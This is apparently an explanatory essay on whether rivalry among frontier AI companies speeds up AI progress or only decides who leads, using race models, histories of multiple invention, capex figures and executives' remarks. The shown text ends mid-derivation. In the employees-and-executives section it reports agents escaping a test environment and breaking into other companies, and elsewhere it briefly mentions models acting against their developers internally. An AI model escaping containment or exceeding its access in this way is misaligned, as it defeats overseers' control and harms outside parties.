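# Whether competition speeds up AI progress or only decides who leads

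## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date. Building one takes so much money and hardware that few companies try. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the lead, followed by Meta and xAI. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in January 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

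Some people think competition between AI developers is a main reason AI advances as quickly as it does, because developers spend more, build sooner or release earlier when others may get there first. Others think chips, electricity, data and shared know-how determine how fast the frontier advances, and competition mostly decides which company leads at any moment. This disagreement is about cause and effect, and is separate from whether one developer would be safer than several.

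### An example with three developers

Suppose developer A reaches some capability in month 0, developer B in month 3 and developer C in month 9. A's lead over the next developer is three months. If A were removed and B and C kept their dates, B would lead and the capability would arrive in month 3, a small delay. If every later capability also came three months late, the frontier would advance at the same speed as before, three months behind. If B had also been ready in month 0, removing A would not have changed the frontier date.

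But B and C might not keep their dates if A were removed, so the schedule doesn't show what would have happened without A. A's researchers, customers and chip orders would go elsewhere, and if B got most of them, it might arrive in month 1. Or B may have been copying A's methods and raising money by pointing to A's success, in which case it might need until month 8 without A. C matters too, although it comes last. A may have hurried only because B and C were behind it, and without them it might have taken until month 12. So removing one company is a different experiment from removing all competition, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

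Real schedules look much like the invented one. On a capability scale that Epoch AI maintains, Google released the first model to score 153 on November 18, 2025. OpenAI followed on December 11, Anthropic on February 5, 2026, Alibaba on May 19 and xAI on July 8. The scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, so the order of Google and OpenAI is less certain than the dates suggest. Without Google, the first model to score 153 would have arrived 23 days later. Without Google and OpenAI, the delay would have been 11 weeks, and without Anthropic as well, six months. These figures assume that the remaining companies would have kept to the same schedules, and the dispute is mostly about how much they would have changed them.

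### Development, release and danger

Those are release dates, but people who say a capability has arrived may mean something else. They may mean the earlier point of development, when the capability first exists inside a company and staff can start to use it. This use is usually called *internal deployment*, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They may also mean the date on which a model crosses a dangerous threshold by becoming able to do some specified harmful thing.

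The gap between development and release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It published the model's system card, which reports safety tests, on April 7, and supplied the model only to a small number of partners for cyber defence, never to the public. In June the company released a successor in two forms, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes: Mythos 5 for vetted partners, and Fable 5 for everyone, with filters that send cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. So in June the general public still could not use the frontier cybersecurity capabilities that Anthropic had had since February. Release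 dates also differ by place. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 model releases, notes that companies have sometimes brought models to Europe late or not at all.

A model can reach a threshold for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic treats the June model as having reached a level it labels CB-1, which means significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the level for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. The date that matters depends on the danger. Outsiders mostly can't misuse a model until it is released or stolen, but a model could act against its developers on their own network, or speed up the building of its successors, once they start using it internally. Models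 that can do AI research may never reach the public. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20 per cent expected public release.

Rivalry may change one of these dates without changing the others, and the release date looks the most exposed. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. A competitor's launch could bring a release forward by a month without the capability existing any sooner. Rivalry could also delay release, even if it speeds up development. One researcher in the interview study expected companies to hold back their strongest models partly for fear of distillation,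 in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

In November 2026 Anthropic moved two of the dates in separate decisions. It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The two decisions are easy to confuse. For example, the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan 2026) is about the release, but the article's text is about the training delay.

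### The inputs to progress

Five inputs go into a frontier model. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. In practice it means specialised chips in data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, against about 10 per cent to China. Energy is the electricity that runs and cools the chips. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says the field has found a way "to turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence". Data is the material a model learns from. Anthropic lists the data for Mythos Preview as public information from the internet, public and private datasets,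 and synthetic data, which other models generate.

Researchers choose what to try and build the systems that train the models. A company can reassign them to other work. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Algorithms are the methods, and algorithmic progress means finding better ones that yield the same capability from less compute. Because a method is an idea, it can spread to competitors in a way that a chip cannot.

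AI systems now do part of the researchers' work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a company's best unreleased model is also an input to its research that competitors don't have.

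Rivalry can affect the pace of AI progress only indirectly, by changing how much of each listed input exists, who has it or how hard people use it. One of the main disputes is whether rivalry increases the supply of chips and electricity or only raises their price.

### Measuring the pace

Any claim that the frontier has sped up needs a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark serves for only a few years at most, because strong models end up getting nearly everything right. Epoch gets round this by comparing models that took some of the same tests, and from the overlaps it estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. The expected score, in Epoch AI's method, is

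$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

where α is the benchmark's slope, the sharpness with which scores climb as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch sets the units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the top ECI score has risen in a roughly straight line by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without this feature. How much a model's accuracy improves with each point depends on the test. On ARC-AGI, which uses abstract visual puzzles, going from 20 per cent correct to 80 takes about 13 points. On WeirdML, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks, the same improvement takes about 35 points, or two and a half years at the present rate.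 At that rate one point takes about 26 days, so a lead of three months is equivalent to three or four points.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November 2026, when the trend line was at about 168. The score was about five months ahead of the trend and near the upper edge of Epoch's forecast range. It might be the start of an acceleration, but Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point, which seems right.

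The index dates models by release, so it cannot show when a capability first existed inside a company. For example, Epoch's list of record-setting models for the spring of 2026 has no entry for Mythos Preview. The index also hides differences between skills. When GPT-6 Astra took first place, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found it behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167, so the leader depended on the skill being measured. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Epoch AI has checked the ECI trend against several other measures. One is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,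 which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The ECI is still hard to replace for a question about dates, because its points can be converted into days.

### Overhang

A delay in AI progress may be temporary because of what researchers call overhang, which is unused potential in hardware or methods that lets progress jump when a restraint is lifted. Suppose every developer stops training large models for six months, and the frontier falls 7 ECI points behind its trend. Meanwhile, chip factories keep delivering, and researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments. When training resumes, the first new models use more chips and better methods than they would have six months earlier, and they might recover 5 of the 7 points at once. The lasting delay would then be 2 points, or about seven weeks. The 5 is a made-up figure, and the size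 of the rebound is disputed. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when one company drops out and its chips go to the others.

### What depends on the answer

The answer matters because it affects how much time a limit on competition could give developers for safety work. Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If rivalry sets the pace of progress, an agreement or law that reduces rivalry can provide time on that scale. If inputs such as chips set the pace, the same measure delays progress by only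 a few weeks or months and mostly gives someone else the lead. The truth could easily be a mixture, since rivalry may be part of why investors pay for so many chips.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a pause can affect a company's lead much more than it affects the pace of AI progress. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large share of such a lead, but it is only about 6 to 12 per cent of the year or two that he wants for alignment research, and even that figure assumes that every other frontier company delayed too.

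The answer also affects whether a safety-minded company should be at the frontier. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Anthropic built filters into Fable 5 to stop competitors from using it to develop frontier models. How much harm that acceleration does depends on how much later, if at all, frontier capabilities would arrive without the company.

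In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing here means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They want the option to gain time, and they say competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. The statement does not include an estimate of how much time the tools would gain.

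## The case that rivalry brings capabilities forward

People who think rivalry sets the pace describe a cycle. Each company fears that another will reach a valuable capability first, so it buys more chips, hires more researchers and spends less time testing a model before release. Others learn from the release what is possible and that customers will pay for it. New companies enter, investors fund old and new ones, and the fear grows. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, calls the result "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning runaway recursive self-improvement. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* cites debt as another pressure. It expresses worry that the two leading companies have to pay off what they owe and justify their valuations, and concludes that only government can slow them.

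The case rests mostly on extra spending and new entrants because they could make a capability exist sooner, whereas shorter testing changes only its release date.

### Race models

Economists have a simple way to work out what spending and entry do to the date. In the model that Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, set out, *n* identical firms try to make the same invention, and the first to finish takes the whole reward. Each firm's spending buys it a rate of success, *h*. A rate of 0.25 a year gives a firm about a 22 per cent chance of finishing within the first year, and an average wait of 1/*h*, or four years. If the firms' attempts are independent, their rates add up, so the expected wait for the first success is

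$$\frac{1}{nh}$$

With *h* at 0.25, one developer takes four years on average and four developers take one. Adding a second developer saves two years, a third saves another eight months, a fourth another four months, and a fifth less than three months. So in this model, losing one company out of five makes little difference, but having several developers instead of one saves about three years.

The model also separates who wins from when. The chance that firm *i* has won by time *t* is

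$$\frac{h_i}{H}\left(1-e^{-Ht}\right)$$

where *H* is the sum of all the firms' rates. The first factor is the firm's share of the total effort, which determines who is likely to win. The second depends only on the total, and it determines how soon anyone succeeds. A company that works harder to catch up raises both, unless its extra effort takes something away from the others.

So far *h* has stayed fixed, but firms would change their spending when rivals appear. Loury assumes that each firm pays the full cost at the start. More rivals mean a smaller chance of earning the money back, so once there are two or more firms, each spends less as the number grows. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. In their version a firm pays a running cost *x* until somebody wins, as well as a fixed cost *F* at the start, and its expected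 profit is

$$\frac{Vh-x}{a+h+r}-F$$

Here *V* is the prize, *r* is the interest rate and *a* is the combined success rate of the rivals. Since *a* and *r* appear only as a sum, rivals affect a firm's choice of speed exactly as a higher interest rate would. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and the firm could finish in three years. A prize of $100 is worth $74 today if the firm has no rivals. With three rivals, each with a success rate of 0.25 a year, it is worth only $8, because somebody else will probably have won by then. The firm therefore has a strong reason to hurry, and each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows.

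A worked case shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent, a firm has to quadruple its spending to double *h*, and the prize is just large enough that a lone developer would choose a rate of 0.25. Leaving out the fixed cost, the expected waits in months are:

| Developers | Rate fixed at 0.25 | Loury | Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 15 |
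| 4 | 12 | 13 | 6 |

With four developers instead of two, each spends about 28 per cent less in Loury's model, where developers commit their spending up front, and about 47 per cent more in Lee and Wilde's, where they pay as they go. In both models, the first success comes sooner with more developers. AI companies commit to data centres years ahead but pay salaries and electricity bills as they go, so it isn't obvious which model fits them better.

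The assumption of independent attempts is harder to defend. AI developers use similar methods and chips, and if all of them are waiting for the same new generation of chips, four attempts may finish at about the same time as one. The arithmetic also doesn't strictly require rivals, because a single company could run four separate teams and finish in a year too. It might not pay for four teams if it had no competitor to beat, but in some other economic models the total amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms.

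In this model, four developers would be no faster than one, as the opposing view holds, only if each worked at a quarter of the lone developer's rate, 0.0625 instead of 0.25. That could happen if they split a fixed stock of chips that one company would otherwise have had to itself.

### What employees and executives have said

Both models also imply that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores the losses its success causes the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a similar problem in AI, where everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing.

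The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 say that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration they expect from automated AI research. Micah Carroll, a signatory who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented that he worries international competition will leave less and less margin for error. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

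This is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because the same pressure would exist even if rivalry had no effect on the pace. If chip deliveries alone determined when each capability arrived, a company that slowed down alone would still lose its lead, and its staff would still correctly give that as a reason not to slow down. The pressure also has limits. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies.

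Executives have been more specific about money. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three, and ends up "out of position" (Smith 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Two months later Altman said that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk to OpenAI than having too much, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. GeekWire's *Not on a hunch* reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2026 that the company would not be conservative and was "investing to be the meaningful leader".

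None of these remarks proves that rivals are the reason. A company with no competitors would also lose money if it built too late, because it would have to turn customers away. Overspending may also cost fairly little. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, made the same comparison as Zuckerberg, but the reason he gave in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* was that the company could put surplus infrastructure to other uses for many years. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (July 2026), Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was getting offers for its compute well above what it had paid, and he attributed the company's aggressive investment to the size of the opportunity and to demand.

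Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, gave a similar account in October. She said Alphabet was short of capacity because customers wanted more compute, and a company has to invest ahead of need: "By the time you need it, it's too late." When asked what winning would look like, she talked about responsible deployment rather than rank (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*).

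Remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic support both sides. In December 2025 he said that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things" (reprinted in Kiplinger). But in February he explained why Anthropic would not buy as much compute as its growth seemed to justify. If it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so he accepted that it might be unable to serve all its customers. He also accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing" (spending recklessly). Ma (2026) reports these February remarks in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, along with Amodei's statement that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the biggest players buy. Fear of bankruptcy therefore limits how far rivalry can push spending, though apparently Anthropic's limit is not far from what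 its rivals spend.

All these people have reasons to exaggerate the effect of competition. A company that blames its rivals for the speed of development escapes some of the blame itself, and can ask for rules that bind everyone instead of slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July petition, so the petition's account of competitive pressure is partly OpenAI's own. Even sincere employees may overestimate the effect, because they see a competitor's launch change their deadlines but can't observe when the same capability would have arrived without that competitor.

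Executives have the opposite incentive when they speak to investors. Few shareholders want to hear that a company is spending billions because its competitors are, so executives have reason to talk about customers instead. Jassy's remark about leadership is therefore stronger evidence of rivalry than it would have been in a petition, and Porat's and Zuckerberg's talk of demand isn't strong evidence that rivalry is unimportant. Taken together, these statements make it likely that rivalry raises spending, but they give almost no idea of how much.

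### Whether early gains compound

Because success attracts more money and talent, some people make the stronger claim that an early advance saves more time overall than it does at first. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues this against researchers who thought that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon do the same work. It argues that progress is roughly exponential for long stretches, so a small push near the start makes a large difference later.

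Conjecture also doubts that others would have done the same work soon. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years only a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game, knew about the technique. Once it became public, developers trained their models to use it. If that history is right, a field with few competitors can leave an easy gain unused for years, which supports the view that rivalry speeds up progress. The example is weaker evidence that any one company speeds up progress today, when several well-funded competitors are looking for the same improvements.

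The claim about compounding met a good objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind pointed out that "exponentials are memoryless". If capability *C* grows in proportion to itself, then

$$C(t)=C_0e^{kt}$$

and a jump at the start to next year's level changes the path to

$$C_0e^{k(t+1)}$$

Every later milestone, however distant, then arrives exactly one year early. An advance saves as much time as the rest of the field would have needed to make it.

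Conjecture replied with an example in which a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 per cent a year to about $12 billion after ten years. If the field started with $10 billion and grew at the same rate, the extra $2 billion would put it one year ahead. After ten years it would have about $74 billion instead of $62 billion, a gap six times as large in dollars but still equal to one year's growth.

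Another commenter suggested that the claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with capability, as it might when AI systems do more of the research. An early doubling would then save more time than a later one, but each would still save only the time the field would have needed to make it. As long as the speed of progress depends only on the capability already reached, a field that jumps to next year's level gains only one year.

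A one-year jump in capability saves more than a year only if it also speeds up later progress. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and capability doubles every year. The jump leaves nine doublings. If it also attracts enough money to make progress 10 per cent faster from then on, those nine take about 8.2 years, so the milestone arrives about 22 months early instead of 12. The compounding argument works in this form only if investors would not have invested that money when the field reached the same level a year later without the jump. If they would have, the faster growth also starts just a year early, and the total saving is 12 months.

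The argument that rivalry brings capabilities forward holds only if investors respond to something besides capability, such as a competitor's sudden success with customers. The usual example is the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, though its effect on the timing of later advances is disputed. An early advance could also bring later milestones forward by less time than the advance itself gained. If a company finds next year's methods today but next year's chips still arrive next year, later milestones arrive less than a year early.

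## The case that rivalry mostly decides who leads

People who think rivalry mostly decides who leads point to how much AI developers share. The developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same papers and hire from the same small group of researchers, who take ideas with them when they change jobs. So an advance becomes possible for several companies at about the same time, and the race only decides which of them makes it first. Without the winner, another company would have made the same advance soon afterwards. On this view, even a company with no rivals would fund the work, because customers would pay well for the result.

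### Simultaneous discovery

Much of the evidence comes from the history of science and invention, where people have often made the same discovery independently. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and argued that an invention becomes inevitable, whoever makes it, once its preconditions are in place. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added the condition that enough investigators are working on the problem. When they are, and the necessary knowledge and tools exist, discoveries become "virtually inevitable". Merton thought that other people would eventually make even a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a good many people to do so.

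In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley found the same pattern among the most famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and eight different people developed steamboats. Some of Lemley's explanations would also apply to AI. When a component such as a battery suddenly gets much cheaper, everyone who was waiting for it can start at once. Most inventions are also small steps in a long series, so people who have reached the same step tend to take the next one at about the same time.

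IPWatchdog (2011) complained that Lemley had not checked whether these cases were real inventions or, more importantly here, whether they were really simultaneous. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, made a more systematic count of about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had at least described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. But the gaps could be long. Gustaf de Laval invented a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons invented a different type in 1884. Two years is a long time in AI, about 28 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the present rate. Even when a second inventor is working on the same problem, losing the first can delay the invention by years.

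Potter's list also includes a case where the available inputs clearly held an invention back. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time were almost certainly not good enough to make a working one. Bell Labs filed its own patent in 1948.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often an idea has a second discoverer, which lists of famous cases can't show. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, only 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is 2 or 3 per cent a year, more likely than not nobody will do so within 20 years. But scientists crowd into problems that look important, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many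 submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years is only 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

Most of what AI companies work on today is not at risk in this way. A model that writes better software or does better research would obviously be valuable, and several rich companies are trying to build one. Chain-of-thought prompting, Conjecture's example of an easy gain that developers left unused for years, was more at risk.

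### Near-ties in AI

Reasoning models are a good example of a near-tie. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, DeepSeek released a preview in November, and Google followed in December. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot both released full reasoning models, which they had trained in similar ways. xAI and Anthropic released theirs in February. So OpenAI was about ten weeks ahead of the next company, and at least six developers had the technique within six months.

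We would expect these dates whether the advance was nearly ready everywhere or the others copied OpenAI. OpenAI's launch proved that the approach worked, and competitors may have started or hurried their own projects in response. Potter tried to leave out inventors who were prompted by someone else's success, such as Thomas Hancock, who apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. By that standard, none of the later reasoning models clearly counts as an independent discovery. The tie between DeepSeek and Moonshot is better evidence of a shared starting point, but both companies had seen OpenAI's launch four months earlier.

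Racing may also produce near-ties. Companies that hurry because of each other may all finish close together, and earlier than any of them would have alone. Lemley takes this possibility seriously. Bell rushed his application to the patent office before his telephone worked, and Eli Whitney filed for the cotton gin after a warning that others might beat him to it. In most of the cases, Lemley found no evidence of an explicit race, though he thinks some inventors may have hurried for fear of rivals they didn't know about. Merton cites a survey in which leading American scientists named rivalry as their most common motive after curiosity.

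Lemley thinks independent invention more naturally suggests "that we would have gotten the new idea anyway". That may be right, but without a race the idea could still have come five years later.

Racing is a poor explanation for some of the historical cases, such as stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another. But AI companies follow each other's releases closely, so racing could explain their near-ties. Showing that rivalry doesn't affect when advances arrive requires an argument about inputs.

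### A race for a fixed pool

In the race models described earlier, each new developer adds its own effort to the total. Suppose instead that there is a fixed pool of chips and researchers, and that one developer with the whole pool would succeed at a rate of 0.25 a year, which means an average wait of four years. If *n* developers share the pool equally, each has 1/*n* of it. Suppose also that a developer's success rate varies with its inputs raised to the power β. If the attempts are independent, the expected wait for the first success, in years, is

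$$\frac{1}{n\times 0.25\times (1/n)^{\beta}}=4n^{\beta-1}$$

Here β is an elasticity: a developer with 1 per cent more inputs has a success rate about β per cent higher. The waits in years for three values of β are:

| Developers | Square root of inputs (β = 0.5) | Proportional to inputs (β = 1) | More than proportional (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

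In the purest version of this view, success is proportional to inputs, so the number of developers has no effect on the date and rivalry only decides who leads. A developer that outbids the others and gets half the pool of inputs will win half the time, but the average wait is still four years.

If success rises with the square root of inputs, four times as many chips only double a team's success rate. Splitting the pool among four developers then raises their combined success rate, and the wait falls to two years. So rivalry could speed up progress without adding any chips. But this result depends on the four attempts being independent. If all four developers run the same experiments and would finish on the same day, they succeed no sooner than one developer with a quarter of the pool, and the wait is eight years. Real developers are presumably somewhere in between, since they repeat a lot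 of each other's work but also try different things.

The wait is longer than four years if the advance needs one very large training run. With β at 1.5, four developers take eight years. In an extreme case, the run needs more than a quarter of the pool, and none of the four can do it until the pool grows. Something like this may have happened before GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies didn't have enough compute to scale up pretraining, the first long stage of training, while also running experiments and serving models, and that they didn't have enough of it in one place.

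β doesn't need a single value for all of AI. It is probably below 1 for small experiments, where the hundredth is worth less than the first, and above 1 for training runs that are barely within reach. The pool also isn't fixed over several years, and whether rivalry enlarges it is a separate dispute.

### Merging the developers

Under the fixed-pool model, rivalry would even slow AI down if very large runs are essential or if developers mostly repeat each other's work. In either case, merging the developers would make capabilities arrive sooner.

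In Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much the US government could gain by combining private companies' compute in one national project, with spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They estimated that by the end of 2027 the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Training runs would reach that size about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

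Pooling accounts for a large part of this. Berg and Ho calculated that it would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing one. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling alone would equal about a year of growth. An Apollo-sized budget also departs less from the trend than it sounds, because at about $244 billion a year it would roughly match what US companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's AI hardware.

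A year's growth in compute does not necessarily bring a year's progress in capability. Berg and Ho point out that developers need to run a series of smaller experiments before a much larger run, and that these take time however many chips are available. They suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. They also leave aside how the government would obtain all the compute and how much such large orders would raise prices.

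Forethought, a research organisation, is less sure in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a merger would speed up the United States at all. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Forethought expects a gain from pooling compute, but thinks more bureaucracy and less innovation could cancel it. China might also respond by merging its own developers or by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects.

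In the fixed-pool model, a merger would not by itself cause a delay, because the new owner could let the four teams keep working separately. Anyone who expects a delay therefore has to argue that the owner would run the project badly. One reasonable argument is that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to drop and how to fix a failing training run. When one of four companies gets these wrong, it falls behind and the others carry on. A merged project has only one management, which probably wouldn't be as good as the best of the four. If the merger cut productivity by a third, the four-year wait in the proportional case would become six years.

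Merton had a similar worry about people who wanted to save research money by ending what they called wasteful duplication. We usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many teams a hard problem needs. Merton warned that if funders pay for only one or two, the discovery may no longer be inevitable. He accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems. For AI, this suggests that a merger would save the most on work developers already know how to do, such as a larger version of an existing training run, and would be riskiest where nobody knows which idea will work.

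Companies may keep duplicating work even when it is wasteful. Forethought gives the example of a market whose revenue is more than double the cost of training. Two projects can then split the revenue and both cover their costs, although one project could have served the market for half the money.

### Whether others would have done it anyway

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe something to people worried about the dangers of AI, and some critics blame those people for starting the race. One defence is that AI would have reached the same point without these companies, only somewhat later. Video game sales would still have paid for better graphics chips, which also suit neural networks. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large models, until somebody's results convinced investors. The latecomers would then have caught up quickly because they would have had better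 chips from the start, which is a kind of overhang. On this account, even if the safety-minded companies gave the field a ten-year head start, the world without them would be less than four years behind. In informal debates, others have put the difference at around five years, and a few at more than ten.

The low estimates hold only if chips mattered more than ideas. If progress needed a long series of insights, each building on the last, cheap chips would not have let latecomers skip any of them. Defenders of the estimates reply that several designs could have done the job of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, so the field didn't depend on one insight.

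Costs have certainly fallen far enough for many people to try. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. But Microsoft might never have built such a site without the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence about a world without OpenAI. It also isn't clear how many people would have thought a very large language model worth paying for before anybody had seen one work. Building one may have been the kind of idea Clancy describes, whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

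The defence is much more convincing for a company that disappeared today, when several others are spending heavily on similar methods, than for one that was never founded. It also only considers the absence of particular companies. The remaining companies would still have had rivals, so even if they had arrived only a year or two later, rivalry could still have hurried them.

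## Whether rivalry produces more chips and power or only bids for them

In the fixed-pool model, a developer that spends more can only take chips and power from others or push up prices. If suppliers respond to the extra spending by building more, rivalry increases the total supply, and the case that it speeds up AI gets much stronger. Suppliers can't build a new chip factory in a month, but they could build many over ten years. The dispute is about how much they expand within the next few years.

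Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan roughly three times as much capital expenditure (spending on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets) in 2026 as in 2024, when they spent about $250 billion. For 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the largest technology companies' spending at more than $400 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which includes Oracle and some leases, puts it at nearly half a trillion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

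The amount of hardware may not have grown in proportion to spending. In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend a little over $640 billion for the year. By October they had added about $90 billion, some of which probably paid for the same memory chips at higher prices. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

### How much compute extra spending buys

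The elasticity of supply, *e*, is the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the quantity of compute *Q* varies with its price *P* as

$$Q\propto P^{e}$$

then total spending *S*, which is price times quantity, varies as *Q* to the power 1 + 1/*e*. Turned round, this gives

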